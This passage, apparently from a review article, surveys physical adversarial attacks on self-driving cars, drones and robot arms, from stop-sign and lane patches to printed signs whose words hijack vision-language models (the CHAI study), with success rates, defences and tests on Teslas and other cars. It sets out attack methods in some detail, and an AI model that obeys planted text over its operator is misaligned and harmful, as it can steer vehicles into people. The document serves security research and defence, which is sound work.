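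They then used the driving simulator SVL, which provides the simulated sign's position. This let the researchers start from perfect detections and randomly delete some at the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo (Baidu's open-source self-driving software) and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars. The simulated car made ten runs for each combination at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

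The car never ran the stop sign, although the attacks had succeeded in up to 71.2% of frames. One of the five attacks, a pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing*, fooled Faster R-CNN in only 5.2% of frames, possibly because the researchers used a different trained copy of the detector. The other four worked at distances where they didn't affect whether the car stopped. For example, another pattern from the same study cut YOLO v3's detection rate between 20 and 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%. But between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, in time for a car at 30 mph to stop.

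#### Designing for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the way designers had used EOT. Earlier attacks drew the sign's size at random, with every size in a broad range equally likely. For a sign of width L at distance D, a camera with focal length f records a width of

s = f · L / D

in the picture. When a car drives at constant speed, D shrinks steadily, and the number of frames in which the sign has roughly size s is proportional to 1/s². The camera therefore records about four times as many frames with a sign between 50 and 51 pixels wide as with one between 100 and 101. The new method, SysAdv, draws sizes in these proportions. It also leaves out distances shorter than the braking distance and those at which the detector rarely finds even an ordinary sign.

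The researchers printed the redesigned signs, filmed them and repeated the simulation. The table gives the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line.

| Detector | Speed | Earlier attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

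As in the worked example, the slower car was harder to fool. The 10% for YOLO v5 also required an extra smoothness term in the design. The redesign raised the average frame-level rate on that detector from 41.0% to 62.3%, with a larger gain at the distances that matter, from 26.6% to 57.4%.

Each figure comes from ten runs, so even zero violations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The comparison covers only cases where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, which excludes YOLO v2 at the two higher speeds and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the study's first experiment, which reports no violations for unaltered signs at any of the three speeds.

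Whether the earlier attacks failed also depended on how hard the car braked. In another test at 35 mph with YOLO v5, the earlier pattern never made the car run the sign when it braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Stopping from 35 mph at the gentler rate takes 36 metres, and the earlier pattern hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 30 metres.

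An older attack that used clothing also did better than the stop-sign attacks. Wang and colleagues digitally inserted Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern into videos, measured the detection rates and simulated a car driving towards the wearer. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many collisions the patterns caused.

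### Pushing a track off course

The redesigned signs work by keeping the tracker from starting to follow the sign in time. Erasing an object that it already follows is harder. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), a different team from the Jia and colleagues who attacked YOLO v5 in 2022, studied this problem in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. With settings recommended for 30 frames per second, a tracker drops an object only after 60 misses in a row. They concluded that an ordinary hiding attack needs a success rate above 98%, since 59/60 is 98.3%. Even at 98.3%, the chance of 60 misses in a row would be only 36% if the frames were independent.

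Jia and colleagues therefore attacked how the tracker predicts movement. A common tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts where its box will be in the next frame, and matches the prediction with the detected box that overlaps it most. The attack erases the real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. Suppose a parked car's box is at position 100 in the picture and the false box at 110. The tracker may estimate that the car is moving 10 pixels per frame and predict its box at 120, then 130. When the detector finds the real box at 100 again, it may be too far from the prediction to match.

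The false track can then continue for 60 frames, or two seconds, and the tracker needs six detections in a row before it follows the real car again. A parked car can seem to pull out into the road, which might make the self-driving car brake suddenly. The reverse attack, in which a car ahead seems to leave the lane, hides the real car for only a fifth of a second, during which a self-driving car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres.

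In tests on 20 video clips from real driving, ten for each scenario, the attack succeeded nearly every time when it controlled three consecutive frames. With one frame, it succeeded 50% or 30% of the time, depending on how much weight the tracker gave each new detection. An attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time.

Jia and colleagues used YOLO v3 in these tests and altered the video files by computer. They computed a new patch for each attacked frame, whereas a printed patch stays the same. They left printed patches to future work and didn't connect the tracker to a planner or a simulated car.

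### Steering a car out of its lane

Lane-centring software finds the lane lines in the camera picture and steers the car between them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked openpilot's lane centring with a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch makes the lane model detect lines that bend to one side, while the painted lines still look normal to people.

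The software limits how quickly the steering can change, so at 45 mph an error in one frame shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to cause errors in many frames in a row, and each error moves the car, which changes the next frame. Ordinary EOT does not account for this dependence because it draws viewpoints at random.

Sato and colleagues accounted for this feedback when designing their patch. After each frame, their program calculated how openpilot would steer, moved a virtual car to match and warped the recorded picture to the new viewpoint. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the car left its lane fast enough with their patch, with a patch designed by EOT on a single frame, and with an extra white line drawn in the same area.

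| Method | 12 m long | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch designed with feedback | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Single-frame EOT | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Extra white line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

The researchers counted an attack as fast enough if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they take as a driver's average reaction time. The 80 scenarios came from 40 recorded drives, each used for one attack that steered the car left and one that steered it right. The lane model came from openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. In the main test, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. The patch was wider than a traffic lane, and the researchers added it to the recordings by computer.

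They then ran openpilot 0.6.6 in the same simulator that Wang and colleagues later used. One scenario had a concrete barrier to the left of the lane, and the other had a truck approaching in the opposite lane. In each scenario, the car started ten times from each of 18 positions, and it hit the barrier or the truck in all 360 runs. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, almost twice as long as the longest patch in the table.

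To test the effect of printing, Sato and colleagues built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's own camera device at it. With the patch, the software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° expected from the design. Without it, the angle was 0.9° to the right.

The researchers couldn't safely or legally put the patch on a public road, so for the real-car test they instead replaced the lane model's output in a 2019 Toyota Camry with false lane lines recorded in the simulator. At 28 mph, the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The collision warning sounded in five of the attack runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated, but cardboard is a poor test of it because a system that relies partly on radar may barely detect an empty box.

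The Camry test shows that openpilot would act on false lane lines and that the car's other safety features did not intervene. But no one has tested whether a printed patch on a real road would produce such lines in a moving car.

A detailed map could reveal the attack, because the lane lines the system detected would not match those on the map. Sato and colleagues note that driver-assistance systems generally lacked such maps, and that small errors in the car's estimated position could cause false alarms. They also tried five ways of filtering the camera image, but at settings that did not harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

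### One object against camera and lidar

Lidar measures distance with reflected laser light, so a sticker that fools a camera hardly affects it. Many researchers have therefore regarded combining the two sensors as a general defence. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a 3D-printed object that both sensors would miss. They altered its shape because shape affects both the points lidar records and how the object looks to a camera.

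Their program started with a 3D model of a traffic cone and moved each point of its surface by at most 2 centimetres along each axis. It minimised the sum of the confidence scores that the camera and lidar networks gave the cone. Apollo combines the two networks' results by fixed rules, which cannot add an object that neither network reports.

The lidar network receives summary figures for each cell of a grid, such as the average height of the points inside. A point is either in a cell or not, which gives no useful gradient, so Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no assignment with a smooth approximation. They added the altered cone by computer to sensor recordings of 100 street scenes, and both networks missed it every time. Random dents of about the same average depth succeeded in only 8% of scenes.

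For the closed-loop test, they ran Apollo 5.0 in the same simulator at 30 km/h on a single-lane road. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Neither sensor's software detected the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker had nothing to follow. All the runs used the same road and cone, so they show that the result was repeatable there but not how often the attack would work elsewhere.

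The evidence from real sensors is more limited. In a test with a lidar mounted on a real car, Apollo 2.5's lidar network detected a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers then lost access to the car, so they tested camera and lidar together on a cone printed at about one-seventh scale. At least one of the two networks detected the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, but both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20.

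Those positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 metres in front of a real car. A car at 30 km/h needs roughly 4 to 6 metres to stop, so the miniature test did not cover the distances at which detection could still prevent a crash.

Cao and colleagues also tested defences. Smoothing the inputs reduced the attack's success from 100% to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect, but the researchers didn't design a new cone to defeat the smoothing. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions. An attacker would then have to find a shape that fools all the sensors.

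### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f · B / d

where B is the gap between the cameras, f is the focal length in pixels, and d is the shift, called the disparity. With B = 0.3 metres and f = 1,000 pixels, a disparity of 20 pixels means a distance of 15 metres.

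A repeated pattern makes the matching ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart in the picture, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, get a disparity of 25 or 15 pixels, and put the object at 12 or 20 metres. The car may then brake for no reason if the object appears too close, or too late if it appears too far away.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a University of Florida announcement from September 2026, describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. According to the university, this weakness affected several sensors, conventional matching algorithms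 and AI models. Rampazzi points out that regularly spaced objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. They also changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and they modified the AI models. The University of Florida announcement gives no success rates, distances, numbers of runs or software versions, so it doesn't show how often the car would brake wrongly. The team is due to present the full study in November 2026.

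Earlier studies support the basic finding. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures which worked on image files did poorly in print, but adding regular gaps to form stripes made them much more effective. Its patches also misled a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested two printed patches with a small unmanned vehicle that carried two cameras 30 centimetres apart. The vehicle approached to within 2 metres and collected about 144 image pairs per test. It had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers estimated the correct disparities with software.

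*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object with a texture that makes its apparent distance blend into that of the background. In a test of the attack on a full set of perception software, the system missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. These failures are more relevant to driving than an error in a distance map alone, because later stages can correct some distance errors.

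### What the simulators leave out

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a crash many times and compare it with an otherwise identical run without the attack. If the car stops for an ordinary cone but hits the altered one, the alteration caused the collision under the simulated conditions. How well this predicts a real drive depends on how closely the simulation matches a real road.

Rendering is one source of error, because the simulated cameras in the lane and cone tests recorded computer-drawn patterns without the faults of a real print or lens. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using detection rates from filmed signs, but they deleted detections independently, whereas real misses come in runs. They also filmed only on sunny days.

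Other vehicles would change the results too. Sato and colleagues assumed a clear road ahead, since a car in front would cover part of the patch. A car in front might also stop at the hidden sign, which would make the car behind it stop. But sudden braking for a false obstacle is more dangerous when another vehicle is following closely.

Researchers mostly test Apollo and openpilot because their code is public, and the versions in these studies are more than five years old. Manufacturers add their own models and safety features, such as radar-based braking or the spatial memorization that some cars use for signs. These would prevent some, but not all, of the simulated crashes. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency braking systems of popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

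The simulated cars also had no driver. The 2.5-second limit in the lane study partly accounts for this in a system like openpilot, which requires an attentive driver. The limit is based on a driver who reacts only once the car begins to drift, but a driver may see the patch earlier. In a study of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over on seeing the standard version of the patch 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane. Stop-sign attacks leave a driver more time, because a person can usually still read the altered sign and brake well before the stop line.

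## Signs whose words are taken as commands

Vision-language models, which take images and text together, can read the words on signs, and an attacker can exploit this. The attacker prints a short instruction on an ordinary sign and puts it in view of a car, drone or robot that uses such a model to plan its movements. The model may then treat the words as a command. This attack differs from putting adversarial stickers on a stop sign, which mean nothing to people and leave the sign readable to them.

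### From reading to obeying

In a typical system, the operator writes a prompt that describes the task, such as choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing. The model receives the prompt together with a camera picture and answers in text, for example "left", and conventional control software carries out the answer. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

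where f_v turns the picture I into lists of numbers, f_t turns the prompt p into numbers of the same kind, and the language model f_l works out the answer y from both. Words on a sign in the picture therefore reach the language model alongside the operator's words, and nothing in the formula marks which of them it should obey.

Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI has conceded that such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, because language models can't reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) separates direct injection, in which the attacker changes the robot's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves a printed notice on a counter or wall. The robot's perception system then passes the text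 on as an observation. The researchers typed the text into the list of observations themselves, so their success rates are an upper limit for real notices, which a robot may misread.

A car has to follow real road signs, so its model can't ignore all text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) therefore treats planted signs as an unavoidable problem for these systems and calls it "trust boundary confusion".

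A sign of this kind works through the meaning of its words. An attacker can write one without the gradients usually needed to design a patch. Blur can erase a patch's fine detail, but words work as long as the camera can record them legibly. Passers-by can read them too, which is a disadvantage for the attacker.

### How CHAI designs a sign

A plain sign often fails. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, a driving model saw a sign with the word "Proceed" and still stopped for pedestrians. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model chose to proceed. Their method, CHAI ("Command Hijacking against Embodied AI"), searches for wording and colours that work in many pictures of a scene:

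maximise Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here π is the sign's wording and appearance, g pastes the sign into picture Iᵢ, f is the whole model, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Like EOT, this method searches for one design that works under many conditions. It needs only the model's answers, so an attacker can use it on a commercial model without seeing how the model works. But Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model many times and knows the operator's prompt.

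In the first stage, a second language model generates short phrases. The program tests each phrase, written in plain, high-contrast colours, on several pictures and returns the results to the model so that later phrases can build on earlier ones. In the second stage, the program searches for the best combination of phrase and colours. It draws random combinations, keeps the most successful, and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. Suppose it starts with two phrases, each with a probability of 50%. If four of the five best signs use the first phrase, a simplified version of the method would raise that phrase's probability to 80%.

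### Pictures, a simulated drone and a small robot

The paper's main success rates are 81.8% on the driving agent DriveLM, 68.1% on drone landing and 95.5% on aerial tracking. Each rate is the share of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so no vehicle moved in these tests. DriveLM is a research system that answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras. Its pictures were real street photographs, while the drone pictures came from a simulator. Burbano and colleagues added the sign to every picture by computer.

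They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. The paper's detailed results for GPT-4o are 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking. The headline figures for these two tasks are different and appear to come from an earlier round of tests. The next table shows the results on pictures that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, CHAI sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, CHAI sign |
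|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Without a sign, GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer, but InternVL2.5 gave it in a third of the driving pictures, so adding the sign raised InternVL2.5's rate on those pictures by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better text recognition. If they are right, models may become easier to attack this way as they get better at reading text.

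The tracking task, which had the highest result, doesn't involve a command. The drone was looking for a Santa Cruz police car, and the attacker labelled a civilian car as one. A person searching from the air might make the same mistake. The driving task is a better test of whether a model follows an order that conflicts with its own description of the scene. In one example, DriveLM reported pedestrians and other vehicles but still chose to turn left through the crossing, as the sign instructed.

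Designing a sign for a single picture raised the attack's success rate on landing from 68.1% to 84.4% on that picture, but reduced it to 48.4% on new ones. SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs text for one picture at a time, succeeded 6.3% of the time on landing, 55.7% on driving and 77.0% on tracking with GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues' claim of a tenfold improvement therefore applies only to landing.

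In a closed-loop test, a simulated drone flew towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there labelled it safe. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and all of them followed the same flight path.

The physical test used a small robotic car in a university corridor, with printed signs placed either on another small vehicle or elsewhere in the scene. GPT-4o gave the answer the attacker wanted 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with it elsewhere. The corresponding rates for InternVL2.5 were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go forward.

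For the runs without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so the test has no blank or harmless sign for comparison. GPT-4o's explanations still suggest that the words caused the difference in results.

Both models are from 2024, so these rates are out of date. The Decoder reports that prompt attacks on a later model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, succeeded at least once in more than 30% of test cases when attackers had ten attempts. That figure covers prompt attacks in general, so it doesn't show how often the model would follow a command on a printed sign.

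### Colour, font and language

According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), a sign's wording matters most, but its appearance can decide whether it works, for reasons the researchers don't yet understand. In the "Proceed" example, the result changed with the sign's colour, but these models can give different answers to the same question, so one pair of pictures isn't enough to measure the effect of colour.

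There is even less evidence about fonts. The CHAI paper describes font, size and placement as part of the design, but its experiments optimised only the wording and colours. Press reports have said that changes of font decided the outcome, which goes beyond what the researchers tested.

Burbano and colleagues also tried signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In the examples they show, the driving model followed all three and turned left, but they report no success rates by language. An attacker could choose a language to hide the message from bystanders who can't read it.

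For comparison, the researchers designed conventional patches for the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of wrong choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. They tested the patches on a different model, LLaVA-1.6, so the figures don't show how much better a sign would do than a patch against the same model.

### Patches against robot arms

Patches without words can also work against vision-language-action models, which control a robot's movements directly. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a patch 25 centimetres wide using one robot-control model, FastWAM, and then used it against four others. They placed the patch under an object that the robot had to handle. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the robot failed, and each figure is based on 400 runs. Liu and colleagues made the earlier patch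 in the table by adapting the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* to FastWAM.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Earlier patch | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 4.5% | 37.8% | 51.3% | 67.5% |
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 63.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 61.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 51.0% | 74.0% |

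The optimised pattern caused failure rates 30 to 56 percentage points higher than a random patch in the same place. The difference was smallest on FastWAM, the model used to design the pattern, because a random patch already disrupted that model badly. Results also varied by task, with Cosmos Policy failing 93% of the tasks in one group and 26% in another.

The patch's placement mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch to fixed spots on the table, away from the object, the models failed between 9% and 50% of tasks. In another test, the robot had to move two objects, with the patch under the second. The robot failed 293 of 300 runs, but in 265 of those it handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which object to disrupt by moving the same patch.

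Another attack, from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), makes the patch look like an ordinary picture. An image generator redraws a harmless image in small steps, and at each step the program adjusts the image towards one that makes the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still. If the attacker can't see inside the model, the program tries many random variations and moves towards those that bring the robot's output closer to the target.

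In simulation, the robot-control model OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without a patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in view. It failed 86.0% with patches that Han and colleagues designed using only the model's outputs, and 79.3% when they designed the patch on a version of the model trained on footage of real robots. The 79.3% result also comes from a simulator, although they label it "physical". Each patch took more than 200,000 queries to design, and an attacker could hardly make that many on someone else's robot without being noticed.

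#### Tests on real arms

Han and colleagues printed a patch and tested it on a real Franka robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch stopped the arm in that demonstration, but the paper's main text covers only this task and gives neither a number of trials nor a failure rate.

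Liu and colleagues also report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot, but they leave the details to a supplement. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the beginning of a robot's task and has to design a fixed patch for the rest. The abstract reports a significant fall in task success in simulation and on real robots but gives no figure. *When Robots Obey the Patch* is, by its own account, the first study of transfer attacks on these models in real-world settings. The simulated failure rates can't be used as estimates of failure rates on real arms.

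### Defences against planted signs

Burbano and colleagues propose filters that look for text in the picture or for injected commands in the model's answer, and also propose training the model to resist such commands. They didn't test any of these defenses. The university says the group also plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions. But they point out in the paper that authentication suits a closed group, such as the members of a household, and would be hard to use on a public street. A car may need to follow a handheld sign from a road worker it has never encountered.

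The researchers also suggest adapting defences that have a mathematical guarantee, but this would be difficult for road signs. For example, a picture fails PatchCleanser's check if the right answer depends on one small sign that a mask can hide.

Han and colleagues tested their patch attack against common defences that transform the camera image before the model receives it. They report that the attack remained effective.

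### Research models and commercial vehicles

The main objection to the driving results is that they come from a research set-up, GPT-4o answering DriveLM's questions, rather than the software of a car on sale. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, asked people in the industry about this. A representative of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, said that the attack would matter only if a single vision-language-action model handled all sensing and control. Mobileye combines several models with separate safety rules. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no vision-language model yet had sole control of a production car.

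In one of Mobileye's examples, the system combines separate outputs from camera, radar and lidar to decide whether to brake. A sign instructing a car to drive into pedestrians would mislead only the camera, since the other two sensors would still detect the people. That protection is weaker if the sign directs the car down a forbidden street with no obstacles to detect. Mobileye says that its maps help with unfamiliar signs, because the system gives less weight to a new sign that other vehicles have ignored. These are the company's own descriptions, and Ismail's article doesn't report a test of CHAI against Mobileye's system.

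However, vision-language models may become more common. In UC Santa Cruz's announcement, published before Ismail's article, Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the CHAI study, said he expected them to play a major role in future robots and other machines that act in the physical world. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* states that driving, drone landing and robotics are rapidly adopting systems built on these models, and gives Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as an example. Both statements come from researchers who study the attacks, not from carmakers. A manufacturer can also adopt such a model without giving it sole control.

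The objection is therefore strong for the cars on sale in February 2026, when Ismail wrote, but weaker for drones. Burbano and colleagues chose general-purpose models partly because several commercial controllers already let people fly drones with them, so a commercial product could use the same model they tested.

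## Tests on cars that are on sale

Mobileye described its safeguards against planted signs but didn't publish a test of them. Outsiders can't check such descriptions by reading a production car's software, but they can put an altered object in front of the car and watch what happens. Three teams published such tests in 2019 and 2020, mostly on Teslas. In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared four car models and found that published attacks on road signs rarely worked on these cars.

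### Stickers, tape and projected pictures

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The test car was a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software from 2018.

Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that Autopilot coped well with damaged or partly covered lane lines, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many imperfect ones. But its sensitivity to incomplete markings also made it accept false ones. The researchers used three small stickers on the road to make the car steer into the oncoming lane. They had hacked the Autopilot computer and reverse-engineered its software, so they knew far more about their target than most attackers would. But an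 attacker could use the stickers without hacking the victim's car.

The lab also attacked the automatic wipers, which rely on a neural network that estimates from a camera image the probability that the windscreen is wet. An adversarial image turned the wipers on in dry conditions. Tesla objected that the researchers had shown the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, a situation no driver would encounter.

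In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla said the lane attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. It did not dispute that Autopilot followed the false lane. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post. The lab concluded that the car had relied only on its camera-based lane recognition, as quoted by Boing Boing (2019). If the software had also detected that the false lane led into oncoming traffic, it could have ignored the stickers.

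The security company McAfee tested older Tesla hardware in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The cars were a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Tesla's first hardware generation and a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. The researchers designed stickers for signs to fool their own webcam-based classifier, then tested them on the cars' cameras. The camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. They kept removing stickers until only a short strip of black tape was left, and the camera still read 85. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

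The error could also affect the car's speed, because its cruise control could adopt the limit the camera read. In the demonstration, the car started to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it got there. The acceleration seemed to happen only the first time the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says that both cars sped up by 50 mph in testing, which is more than McAfee itself reported.

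McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye of its findings in the autumn of 2019. Both were grateful but announced no plans to change the existing system, and Mobileye said that its newer cameras handled such cases. McAfee checked this only once, in a very limited test of a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, and did not reproduce the error. Mobileye added, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), that autonomous vehicles would combine sensing with other data, such as crowd-sourced maps.

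In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used projectors and digital billboards to show "phantoms", flat pictures of people, cars or signs that a driver-assistance system treats as real. They tested a Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5 and 3, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but doesn't control the car. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a stop sign that appeared in a billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. In a Renault Captur with the Mobileye system, a sign projected from a drone changed the displayed speed limit from 30 to 90 km/h, according to Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*.

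A phantom is an accurate picture of an object, unlike an adversarial sticker, which makes a model misread one. Mobileye made this point in its reply, according to the researchers in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*. It said there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" because the system had seen an image of a road sign and accepted it. Tesla declined to comment because some early tests used an experimental stop-sign feature that required changes to the car's configuration. The researchers answered that these changes had not affected the tests in which the car braked for projected people or followed projected lane lines towards oncoming traffic.

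Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car brakes for an obstacle detected by the camera even if radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing. If so, several sensors do not protect a car from false obstacles, because one detection is enough to make it brake. As a defence, they combined four small neural networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, the combination detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

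All three tests used hardware or software that is now at least six years old. Each test covered only one or two systems, so even at the time they could not show how common the weaknesses were.

### Four car models and three attacks

Wang and colleagues set out to measure how well printed attacks on signs work across current cars. They knew of only two earlier studies that had tried such attacks on a commercial vehicle. Each study tested one car model and tried each attack only once. In one of them, Jia and colleagues drove past two altered speed-limit signs in 2022.

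The researchers tested four of these five cars: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car they left out or which results belong to which car, so they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 displays stop signs, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of the five brands, including the brand they had not tested, and assumed that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested, so "at least" is too strong.

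Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks from three studies: the version of RP2 designed for detectors, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and Jia and colleagues' attack. These were the only printed hiding attacks known to have transferred between research models in physical tests. None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5% of cases (63.5% in the original study), 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% (originally 98.8%). The attacks' later failures are therefore unlikely to be due to poor reproduction.

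For each attack, the researchers designed one pattern using YOLO v5 as the surrogate model and another using Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They tested five pairings of car and sign, which made 30 combinations with the three attacks and two surrogate models. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign and keeping to the 5 mph speed limit.

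An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign had to appear on the display before the car passed it, but a speed limit could appear as the car passed the sign, because these cars show a new limit only then. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original study | Combinations that worked on the cars |
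|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successes were against C2's stop-sign recognition, and both held in all three runs. The researchers generated the successful RP2 pattern with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate model and the other pattern with YOLO v5. Neither attack worked when they swapped the surrogates. The attack with the best transfer rate between research models failed on every car, even though Jia and colleagues had reported success on a commercial vehicle.

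The 51.6% and 6.67% figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The first is an average of rates measured on the output of research models, usually frame by frame. The second is the share of combinations that kept a sign off a car's display. The two figures would probably have differed even if the cars had used the same models as the original studies.

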